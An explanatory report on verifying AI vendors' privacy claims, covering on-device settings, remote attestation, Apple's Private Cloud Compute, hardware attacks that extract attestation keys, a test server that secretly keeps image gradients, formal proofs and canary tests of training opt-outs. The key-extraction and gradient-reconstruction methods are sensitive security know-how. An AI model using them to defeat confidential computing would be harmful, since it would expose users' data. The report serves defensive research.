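The user can get updates without exposing any data by keeping two copies of a virtual machine. One contains no private files and goes online to fetch new versions and models. The user then disconnects it, makes a fresh copy, and moves the documents into that copy, which never goes online. The same approach works for model weights, which are ordinary files. It doesn't work for AICore, because Android manages Gemini Nano's downloads itself, so the phone must go online at least once. After that, AICore's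 features work without an internet connection, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. Users can check this in airplane mode.

Someone who never updates also misses security fixes. This matters less when the program has no network connection, because an attacker who took control of it through a malicious document could damage the user's files but couldn't send them anywhere.

### Samsung's on-device setting

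Some vendors offer a setting that lets the phone stay online but is supposed to run its AI features locally. On Samsung's Galaxy phones, it is called "Process data only on device". According to an updated version of *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), Samsung's documentation in January 2025 allowed training on queries sent to its cloud models, but not on those processed on the phone.

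Matei (2025), in *Use Galaxy AI without sending data to Samsung*, reports that a Galaxy S24+ with the setting on could still translate calls, transcribe recordings, suggest replies and remove noise from audio. It could no longer summarise notes or web pages, compose text, or use any of the AI photo-editing and drawing tools. Samsung's *How to Tell On-Device and Cloud Galaxy AI Features Apart* (2026) also lists translation as an on-device feature, and summaries and image editing as cloud features. Gemini Nano can summarise text on a phone, so the division isn't purely technical.

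The setting covers only Samsung's own features. SlashGear's *Samsung Users* warns that the Gemini and ChatGPT apps on the same phone still process data in the cloud.

No one appears to have published an independent test of whether a Galaxy phone stops sending AI data to Samsung when the setting is on. Matei lists the features that remain available but did not record the phone's traffic. A tester could begin by turning the setting on, then disconnecting the phone and trying every feature that should still work. The setting needs to be on first because a feature that fails offline with it off may still be able to run locally. A Samsung forum user, userZNnTdcqwZP (2025), complained that such features don't switch to local processing when the connection drops, and that the user has to turn the setting on by hand.

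To find out whether the features that work offline still send data when the phone is online, the tester would have to reconnect it and compare its network traffic when the setting is on and when it is off, as researchers did with smart televisions.

### What a local model can't yet do

A user who keeps everything on the device has to accept smaller models. *Browser Immune System (BIS)* (Mayoral-Vilches and Worrel, 2026) describes a browser extension that checks web pages for threats such as password theft. Its 2.44 GB model runs entirely on the user's graphics processor, so the contents of the page never leave the computer. On a powerful laptop, it answered a yes-or-no question about a page in about 150 milliseconds and gave the right overall verdict on seven of eight test sites. But on eleven real public pages, two of its seven questions raised false alarms over ordinary scripts and login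 forms. It also wrote explanations at only 10.5 tokens a second, so a 100-token answer would take almost ten seconds.

Because local models are limited, Google has connected some on-device features to larger models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes servers meant to process data as sensitive as screen contents and encrypted messages without letting Google read them. According to the same document, Pixel phones use these servers to summarise recordings in more languages and to improve Magic Cue, which offers suggestions based on the user's own information.

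In 2022, the approved routes out of the Private Compute Core carried model downloads, private lookups and combined statistics. Now an on-device feature may also have a user's own content processed in a data centre, so a missing internet permission no longer shows that this content stays on the phone. Google says these requests appear in the phone's network log, which would let a user see that data left the phone, but not what the server did with it.

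## Remote attestation of cloud AI

Remote attestation provides some evidence for a vendor's claim that its servers keep nothing about a user, a claim that none of the methods described so far can test. The server's hardware sends a distant device a signed statement identifying the software the server is running. If outsiders can examine that software and see that it deletes each request, the user no longer depends entirely on the vendor's word.

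The hardware is often a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides a program's data from the machine's owner. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP among the main kinds. Both encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, so even an administrator who controls the server's operating system shouldn't be able to read the data inside.

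### From a hardware key to a signed report

Attestation starts with a secret signing key inside the chip. The chip maker issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can verify that a signature came from a genuine chip, provided nobody has extracted the secret key.

The chip also needs a reliable record of the software. A server starts in stages, and before each component runs, the previous one computes its hash and adds it to a register, a small store that software can extend but not overwrite. The rule is

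new = H(old || H(component)),

where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The final value is the measurement, which identifies everything the server has loaded and the order in which it loaded it.

A toy hash function shows the effect of changing one component. Let H square a number and keep the remainder after division by 97. The approved firmware, operating system and AI program are the numbers 12, 45 and 33, and the register starts at 00. Someone then alters the operating system from 45 to 46:

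| Component | Hash, approved | Register, approved | Hash, altered | Register, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 47 | 75 | 47 | 75 |
| Operating system | 85 | 70 | 79 | 72 |
| AI program | 22 | 86 | 22 | 93 |

In the approved column, for example, the operating system's step joins 75 and 85 to make 7585, whose square leaves a remainder of 70 when divided by 97. The measurement changes from 86 to 93 even though the AI program is the same. The altered operating system can't hide the change, because the firmware recorded its hash before starting it. It could only add more values to the register to try to bring the result back to 86. That is easy with 97 possible results, but a common real hash function has 2^256.

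A user's device can then check the server as follows:

1. The device sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a public encryption key. The matching secret key stays inside the protected environment.
3. The device checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker's certificate and that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. It checks that the measurement matches a release in a transparency log.
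5. Only if every check succeeds does it encrypt the user's data with the key in the report and send them.

Without the nonce, a server could replay a report made before its software was altered. The report also needs to include the encryption key, because a server running altered software could otherwise forward an unaltered server's report and substitute its own key.

### A request to Private Cloud Compute

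Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or Mac. It built the servers around its own chips and, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, left out remote login for administrators and general-purpose logging, because either could expose users' data during a repair. The servers also create new disk encryption keys at every restart and discard the old ones, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

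Apple still has to know that a request comes from an eligible device, preferably without learning whose device it is. It uses blind signatures for this. Let N and e be Apple's public numbers and d its secret one, with all results below being remainders after division by N. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple m·rᵉ. Apple signs this by raising it to the power d, giving mᵈ·r. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen.

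With N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2, the device computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. Apple computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the device halves this to get the signature, 14. Anyone can confirm the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, which is the token. Apple can't connect the 7 it signed to the 5 it later receives, because other tokens would also have produced a 7 with a different r.

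Apple's description and the study by Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, give this sequence for a request:

1. The device shows Apple's identity service that it may use the system, and obtains a long-lived token.
2. Through a relay that another company operates, it uses the long-lived token to obtain a batch of one-time tokens. Both kinds have blind signatures.
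3. The device receives a list of servers that are probably free, and checks their attestations against the transparency log.
4. It encrypts the request and the long-lived token so that only those servers can read them, attaches a one-time token, and sends everything through the relay.
5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and forwards the request.
6. A server decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

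The relay receives the device's network address but doesn't pass it to Apple's servers. The servers can read the request, but the relay can't. Apple's load balancer, which picks the servers, therefore can't identify the sender and direct that person's requests to a compromised machine. This protection fails if Apple and the relay operator share their records.

The last step depends on software, because encryption can't make a server delete what it has decrypted. Apple therefore publishes the software image of every production release, and user devices won't send data to a server whose measurement isn't in the log. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image, so new software could handle requests for almost three months before outsiders can inspect it. Apple can't substitute a different image later, however, because the measurement is already public.

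Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for inspecting the system. With the Virtual Research Environment, anyone with a recent Mac and 16 GB of memory can download a release, start it in a virtual machine, modify it, and run demonstration models. Apple also publishes the source code of selected parts, including the code that checks attestations and the filter for outgoing logs. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on the system, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack. The virtual machine needs changes to the boot process and the kernel (the core of the operating system), so testing it can reveal faults in the software but not in the servers' hardware.

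### The view from the user's device

Dittmar and colleagues examined the system from the device side. They turned off the system protections on a Mac mini to watch its programs exchange messages, then confirmed the results on an iPhone 16 of the kind Apple provides for security research. The devices used the published protocol, and a program on them validated the servers' attestations.

Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, so researchers can match a server's measurement to a published image but can't confirm that the image was built from the published source code. To find out what the image does, they have to study machine code from which Apple has removed the function names.

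For people who want AI only on their own device, Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. Samsung's on-device setting is supposed to do this for Galaxy AI. Apple's operating system determines in the background whether a request goes to the cloud, without notifying the user. In macOS 15.4, proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran locally, while summarising a text, turning it into a table and drafting a reply to an email used the cloud. Dittmar and colleagues also write that once a user enables Apple Intelligence, all of that user's emails go to Apple's servers for summarising. Their results don't support this, because they list the automatic summaries in Mail as local and only the separate "Summarize" function as a cloud feature.

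The researchers then altered the tokens on their devices to learn what the servers really check:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use tokens from another Mac | Accepted |
| Use an expired one-time token | Rejected |
| Use a one-time token again | Accepted two to five times |
| Replace the whole long-lived token with zeros | Rejected |
| Replace only its type, nonce and signature with zeros | Accepted |

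Apple's public source code includes a check of the long-lived token's signature, but the servers accepted a signature made of zeros, so the check was apparently inactive. This didn't let strangers in, because every request still needed a valid one-time token, and reusing one-time tokens mainly uses some of Apple's computing time. The mismatch is more worrying for verification, because someone who had carefully read the public source code would have been wrong about what the servers do.

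Each one-time token contains a hash of the long-lived token and a random value called the salt. Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can tell which requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes a request gets all three. It receives the long-lived token with every request anyway, so the salt seems to give a dishonest server little new information. Apple's documentation stated that servers use the salt to confirm that the two tokens belong together, but the servers accepted a mixture of tokens from two Macs, so they evidently didn't check this.

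The researchers also asked the model benchmark questions from December 2025 to early March 2026, and found that its answers didn't depend on earlier requests. That fits Apple's claim to store nothing, but a server could keep every request without using any of them in its answers.

Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. Leaving them unchanged is defensible for the reused tokens, because Apple carries the risk.

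### Apple's move into Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google Cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use, while Apple's own servers remain in service. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, point out that the change adds independent hardware safeguards but also widens the group of companies that users have to trust. On Apple's servers, the user relies mainly on Apple and the relay operator. A request that goes to Google Cloud depends on more parties:

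| Company | What the user relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Apple | Approving the software and logging each release |
| Relay operator | Keeping the device's network address from Apple |
| Google | Securing the building, and the Titan chip that checks how a server starts |
| Intel | Isolating the virtual machine and certifying its attestation key |
| NVIDIA | Protecting the data on the graphics processors that run the model |

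Apple tries not to depend too much on any one vendor. It keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation has to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so forging Intel's signature, for example, shouldn't be enough. The encryption keys are in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input. Apple also thinks outsiders should be able to inspect the software that runs underneath the virtual machines. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple developed an open-source version of that software together.

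Running Private Cloud Compute outside Apple's data centres involves much more than renting ordinary protected servers. In a talk covered by Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, described four levels of cloud AI security. The lowest relies on company policy, and the highest includes defences against tampering in the hardware supply chain. Apple says trusted execution environments alone aren't sufficient.

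Apple said it would add the protections gradually during a preview over the summer of 2026, but didn't list which were missing at the start. It also promised to publish an updated security guide later in the year and to give researchers access to live servers. That access could help answer hardware questions that researchers can't resolve using a virtual machine.

### Google's and WhatsApp's services

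Pixel phones send some of their requests to Private AI Compute, a service that runs Google's Gemini models on Google's own chips. When it launched in 2025, Google said an outside auditor had approved the design, and that it planned further attestation and "deeper independent verifiability." Apple had promised from the outset that outsiders could inspect every production software image, while Google's first users had to rely much more on the auditor.

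That auditor, the security company NCC Group (2025), reviewed, among other things, the rules for data leaving the system and what a crashed program might expose. It noted that it could not fully cover several components, including the attestation between the front-end and model servers, the relay that hides users' addresses, and the transparency log. A user would rely on these components to check the service without an auditor. An audit also describes a system at one time, whereas a device can repeat an attestation check for each connection.

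Meta's Private Processing does a similar job for AI features in WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported a weakness that affects it. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard encryption for internet connections. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. In all seven, after a device had checked a legitimate server, an attacker could make it encrypt its data for a malicious one.

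The weakness arises because the protocol verifies a server's software but not its location. SC Media reports that the flaw received a high severity rating and also affects Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product. Apple issues a certificate for each server, and its devices encrypt data directly to the keys of servers they have checked, which should make this kind of diversion harder.

### Stealing the key from the hardware

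Every check so far assumes that the secret signing key stays inside the chip. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on that assumption, all using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket:

| Attack | Memory type | Protection attacked | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
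| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected memory addresses so that an attacker can corrupt data or replay old data (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap only monitors the traffic between processor and memory, but that was enough to extract the attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

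*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the listening attack to the newer memory in current servers. The paper explains that those servers' processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produce the same encrypted value. An observer can learn to recognise these values and work out secrets from them without breaking the encryption. The researchers bought their equipment second-hand, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted an Intel-certified key from a machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date.

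With that key, the researchers could sign reports for software that ran without any protection. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. If a service relied on these reports alone, a phone would find a valid signature, the expected measurement and its own nonce, and would then send the user's data to a machine whose operator could read everything. Inspecting the transparency log and the published image would not reveal the attack, because the log would be correct and the image harmless even though the server ran other software.

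The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to a server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that it also requires control of the kernel. A remote hacker is therefore unlikely to manage it, but the company that operates the data centre has both.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that its technology is not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same view, according to Chuang and colleagues, who add that Intel told them no update could change the encryption in existing processors. This position is reasonable for customers who trust the cloud company but worry about hackers or a single rogue administrator, but much less helpful for those who use attestation so that they don't have to trust the company at all. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises users who face physical attackers to avoid shared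 infrastructure run by providers they can't trust, and to use the technology as extra protection on dedicated hardware.

### Attacks that need no visit to the data centre

Several attacks from 2026 did not even require physical access, at least on AMD processors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one from ETH Zurich. During startup, a server's firmware, which the cloud provider controls, can interfere with how the processor routes memory traffic. The processor then fails to set up the table that protects virtual machines from the host, but still reports success. The host can then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD published its advisory in April 2026, with firmware updates for three generations of processors.

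Updates help only if users can tell whether a server has installed them. AMD ties each signing key to a firmware version, so a device can accept only reports from patched firmware. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software-only way to extract the root secret behind these keys from first-generation SEV-SNP processors. An attacker with that secret could make an unpatched machine appear up to date.

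The April patches did not end the problems with memory routing. *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes another way to manipulate the same internal connections, which again lets a malicious host forge valid reports. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported a further attack, Skyfall, that exposes data in protected virtual machines.

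Apple's servers at Google use Intel processors, so the attack most relevant to them is another one from September. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built an interposer that drops writes to memory. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and doesn't detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The device is cheap, takes minutes to install, and runs at the memory's full speed, so it is harder to notice than earlier ones that had to slow the server down.

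No one appears to have reported such an attack on Private Cloud Compute. Someone who forged an Intel report would still have to get past the second vendor's attestation and Apple's list of approved hardware, and would probably need access to a machine on that list. The list rules out using an attacker's own server, but it can't stop a technician in Google's data centre from fitting an interposer to a listed one.

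Apple, unlike Intel and AMD, counts physical attackers among the threats it plans for. When it prepares its own servers, it photographs their components in high resolution, seals each machine with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process, and Apple waits until it is finished to issue the certificate that user devices check for. These steps take place in private, so users can't check them remotely. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), issued with a report from the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers this kind of preparation, but only for the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the expansion to Google Cloud.

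Apple also limits the damage from a single compromised server. A device encrypts each request for only a few servers, so a compromised one can read only a small share of all requests, and its operator can't choose whose. This protects a specific target, such as a journalist, fairly well, but it doesn't protect the people whose requests happen to reach that server.

Chuang and colleagues report that some other services now verify that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only individual processors known to be in one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the attestation, and Intel has published a scheme that lets owners endorse their machines. These measures would expose a key stolen from a server and used elsewhere. They can't detect a dishonest owner, because the company that operates the machine supplies the evidence about who can physically access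 it.

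## What attestation does not prove

If every check in a remote attestation succeeds, and nobody has stolen a key or tampered with a server's memory, the user's device can confirm exactly which program will receive the user's data. But the signed report identifies the program only by its hash, which doesn't show whether the program keeps a copy.

Attestation certifies the exact binary a machine is running, but the user has to trust the vendor that the binary behaves well. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) drew this distinction two decades before Apple built its attested AI service. It gives the example of someone who asks whether a remote machine is running the email program Outlook 5.1, but really wants to know whether that program follows some security policy.

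One complaint about attestation is that a program's hash can change when nothing important has. If users can install 20 patches in any combination, the program has 2^20 (about a million) possible versions, each with its own hash, even if nearly all behave alike. This is less of a problem for a cloud service, where one company decides what every server runs.

Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting the behaviour itself. Their trusted virtual machine is a program that, like Java's, runs other programs written in a portable form. It could confirm in advance that a program cannot open arbitrary network connections, monitor it while it runs, and attest to the result. The distant party would still have to identify the virtual machine by its hash and trust it, but experts could examine that one component instead of every program it runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a similar system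 for AI agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job.

### Two programs that pass the same checks

In September 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, a way to show that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The camera's sensor signs the raw image. Private Cloud Compute, Apple's attested cloud service, then checks the signatures and develops the image into an ordinary JPEG file. It must decrypt the photograph to do this. Apple says nobody, including Apple, can see the data during this process.

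Husain and Nguyen asked whether attestation rules out an Apple-approved program that learns from the photographs or keeps information derived from them. They noted that the photographs would make unusually good training data, because each one pairs unprocessed sensor readings with verified camera details and a finished picture.

A simulation of an attested photo service used two server programs and a client. Each program accepts a JPEG, resizes and re-encodes it, and returns the result. A signing key stands in for the chip's secret key, and a signed list for the transparency log. The client accepts a photograph only if the signatures are valid and the program's measurement is on the list.

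The first program keeps nothing. The second does the same visible work, but in the background it also runs one AI training step on a 64 by 64 pixel copy of the photograph and saves about 48 KB of the resulting gradient.

Husain and Nguyen put both programs on the list and sent each 27 public-domain photographs. The client accepted every response, and the two programs returned identical JPEGs, byte for byte. When the researchers took the second program off the list, the client rejected it, so the checks were working. Over five repetitions, the second program's median response time was 0 to 2.1 milliseconds longer than the first's. A client that measured time precisely might detect this delay, though a better-designed program could probably hide more of it.

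The client predictably accepted both programs, since it accepts any program on the list and the researchers wrote the list. The experiment illustrates a logical point but doesn't reveal a fault in a real service. Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple trains on these photographs, or that their testbed reproduces Private Cloud Compute, where outsiders can't run their own programs.

The hidden copy takes little time or storage. With a 4.8 MB photograph, the first program took 87 milliseconds and the second took 90, including the time to save the gradient. Gradients from a million photographs would take up about 48 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

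### How a gradient gives back the picture

A neural network calculates its answers using weights. To train it, a program measures the error in an answer and works out, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. The list of these numbers is the gradient, and the program uses it to adjust the weights.

The numbers also depend on the picture. In the first layer of Husain and Nguyen's network, each unit multiplies every pixel value x by a weight w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, called the bias:

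z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Let d be the rate at which the error changes as z increases. A small increase in w₁ changes z in proportion to x₁, so the gradient for w₁ is d·x₁. The gradient for the bias is d. Anyone who has both gradients can divide the first by the second to get the pixel value x₁, provided d isn't zero.

For example, if three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and d is −0.4, then the gradients for the weights are −0.08, −0.20 and −0.36, and the gradient for the bias is −0.4. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back the pixel values.

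Husain and Nguyen recovered all 27 small pictures in this way. The largest error in any pixel was 0.00000006, which they attributed to rounding. The saved gradient is the picture with every value multiplied by the same number, which also explains the size of the file. A 64 by 64 picture with three colour values per pixel contains 12,288 numbers, which take up 48 KB at four bytes each.

Other gradients can reveal much less. This one came from a single photograph and a layer that connects every pixel to every unit. If a program summed the gradients from many photographs before saving them, the same division would generally give a blend of the pictures. The method also recovers only the small copy, in which a face might be recognisable but a page of text would not be readable. A gradient for a 512 by 512 copy takes 3 MB, and one for the full photograph takes about 16 times as much space as the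 JPEG.

A company could truthfully state that it deletes every photograph and still keep gradients from which it could rebuild small copies. This matters more for how people read a vendor's promises than for outright theft, because a program written only to steal photographs would do better to save the JPEGs.

### Would inspection catch the second program?

Apple could reply that its own rules would require it to publish the second program's software image, where researchers could find the training code, but in the experiment nobody looked for it.

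The reply is convincing for a program as crude as this one, which contains a library for training neural networks and writes a file for every photograph. A competent reviewer would probably notice both. The files would also be less useful on Apple's own servers, which discard their disk encryption keys at every restart, because Private Cloud Compute is designed not to have the lasting storage that the testbed gave the program. A real cheating program would need to get the gradients off the server, so reviewers can concentrate on how data can leave and don't have to judge the purpose of every calculation.

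A carefully hidden program would be much harder to find. Apple publishes the source code of only some parts and doesn't offer reproducible builds, so reviewers have to work mostly from machine code without function names. They may also have to wait up to 90 days for the image. The published source code can also mislead them. Apple's servers accepted a false signature made of zeros, and Dittmar and colleagues discovered this because the servers responded differently from what the code suggested. Comparing responses in this way might not reveal a program that secretly saves gradients, because it can still return the right response.

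Researchers can also run the image in Apple's virtual machine and watch what it stores. This test covers only the photographs and conditions they try, and deceptive software could detect the virtual machine. Husain and Nguyen add that reproducible builds wouldn't be enough either, because reviewers would still have to analyse the model weights, the configuration and the other files the program loads.

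Inspection therefore deters Apple from misusing data more than it proves that Apple hasn't. If Apple secretly collected photographs for training, it would leave permanent public evidence against itself, which is a large risk to take for some training data. But a user who sends a photograph today can't know whether anyone has thoroughly examined the current release, and may be sending it before anyone can.

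### Closing the exits

Husain and Nguyen recommend that the photo program have only temporary memory, with no persistent storage or outbound connections except those that are necessary and independently audited. They want Apple to document exactly what enters the service, what leaves it and what remains afterwards. They also recommend a rule against computing or keeping gradients and other unnecessary data derived from the pictures, and an independent review of the whole program and its permissions.

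The limits on storage and connections seem the most useful, because reviewers can check them without understanding why the program performs a calculation. A ban on computing gradients would be harder to enforce and would add little, since a gradient that disappears with the rest of the memory after each request does no harm.

Full disclosure matters because the service can't close every connection. Husain and Nguyen report that, according to Apple's privacy notice, the service sends sensor identifiers and selected photo metadata to Apple. Such a record can contain more than its label suggests. In the first version of the experiment, the second program replaced an ordinary hash in its service record with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that is similar for similar-looking pictures. The client accepted the response without checking that field. The researchers treat this as an incidental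 difference and removed it from their later test, but it shows how information about a picture can leave through an approved record. A real service would need a fixed, published format for each field, and reviewers would need to check how the program fills it in.

Developing the photographs on the phone would avoid exposing them to the cloud, but Husain and Nguyen say the process would have to remain trustworthy even if the phone's operating system were compromised, which is difficult.

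### Proving that nothing stays behind

Reviewers who want to cover every possible photograph, including those they never test, need a proof. Let K(x) be everything that the service stores after processing photograph x or sends to anyone except the user. The claim to prove is that

K(x) = K(x′) for any two photographs x and x′ with the same permitted records.

This is noninterference, the precise version of "nothing leaks", applied to a server, with an exception for the records the service is allowed to keep. Husain and Nguyen's second program violates it because K(x) includes the gradient.

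For a machine-checked proof, someone writes the claim in a formal language, together with a mathematical model of the processor that runs the program. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a relatively small program called a proof checker checks every step. Writing the proof is a good task for AI because nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The work took a few weeks. It produced 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

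EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 existing test programs each exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, an open processor design. They don't show that the tested libraries are free of other bugs. A Russian-language summary, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed.

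None of these properties would expose the second photo program, which can save a gradient for every photograph without crashing. Unlike a crash, which is visible in a single run, this kind of leak appears only when someone compares what runs on two different photographs leave behind, so a proof of noninterference has to cover every pair of runs. The proofs of memory safety would still help, because attackers often exploit memory errors to extract data from programs that were not written to leak it.

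*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported the closest result to a proof of confidentiality in November. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the statement of the properties and the model of the processor. These proofs concern attackers outside the conversation, while the photo service has to be safe from a program allowed to read the data. But they show that AI can now prove properties about secrets in widely used, unmodified software.

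Both projects worked on machine code, which Haldar and colleagues had considered too low-level for this purpose in 2004. Machine code suits attestation well because the measurement identifies a binary and the proof describes what that same binary does, so nobody has to match it to source code or trust the compiler. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the 64-bit ARM instruction set, which Apple's chips also use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announces a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86, the instruction set of the Intel processors in Apple's servers at Google.

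A proof for a whole AI service would be much larger. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a file with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. At that rate, a system with ten million instructions would need about 330 million lines, less than twice what Claude has already written. The real number is probably higher, because real servers run many threads at once and use graphics processors, which these proofs don't model. It might be better to give a small program sole control over storage and connections, and prove that this program lets nothing else out. That proof would hold whatever the AI model computes.

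Someone also has to choose the right property to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. For example, if K(x) leaves out crash reports, a service could satisfy the proof and still leak photographs when it crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) discusses a program that its developers had proved correct. In 105 million test runs, the application code had no memory errors, but the tester found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

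### Checking code that the vendor keeps secret

Outsiders can check a proof about a binary only if they have the binary. For vendors who won't publish theirs, Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes using attestation for the inspection as well:

1. The vendor gives its source code to a build program in a trusted execution environment. This program compiles the code and signs a certificate with the hash of the source and the measurement of the result.
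2. The vendor gives the same source code to an audit program, also in a trusted execution environment. This one runs tests or checks a proof, then signs a certificate with the hash of the source and the verdict.
3. The user's device checks that both certificates contain the same source hash, and that the measurement in the first one matches the server it is talking to.

Outsiders must be able to inspect the programs that build and audit the vendor's code, but they never see the code itself. Imamura's prototype covers only the audit certificate. It runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for common security problems, inside Intel's SGX. This is a much weaker check than verifying a proof of noninterference, which the design also allows.

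The value of a certificate depends on the audit behind it. Passing a set of tests shows only that those tests found no failure, while a checked proof covers every case within its assumptions. A vendor could run many audits and show users only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises users to specify in advance which audits they require. A vendor that ran the audit on its own machine could also extract the hardware's signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, and forge the audit result. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no stake in the outcome.

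## Settings that act on the vendor's servers

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that outsiders could check what its servers run. Most online AI services don't allow such checks, and their users can only change settings, which may tell the vendor not to train on their chats, not to keep a history, or to turn off AI for the whole account. After a user changes one of these settings, the device still sends the same messages to the same servers, so a traffic capture usually can't show whether the vendor follows the setting.

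*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of AI developers' privacy policies, found that OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out of training, and that Anthropic had announced in August 2025 that it would train on chats unless users opted out. Google and Meta stated that they could train on conversations but gave no clear way to opt out.

To check an opt-out, an outsider has to look for side effects, such as model output containing information that only an opted-out user ever typed.

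### Planting a random string

The most rigorous test uses a canary, and it depends on choosing the canary by lot:

1. The tester writes N strings that differ only in their random digits, such as "the boathouse code is 4819-2207-6635".
2. The tester draws one of them at random and publishes a hash of the choice combined with a secret random number. This lets others confirm later that the tester didn't pick the string afterwards.
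3. In an account with training turned off, the tester types the string into several chats.
4. When the vendor releases a newly trained model, the tester opens a fresh account and measures how probable the model finds each of the N strings.
5. The tester ranks the strings, with the most probable first.

The usual measure is the loss. For a string of tokens t₁ to tₘ, it is

loss = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)],

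where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A string the model has seen in training should tend to have a lower loss.

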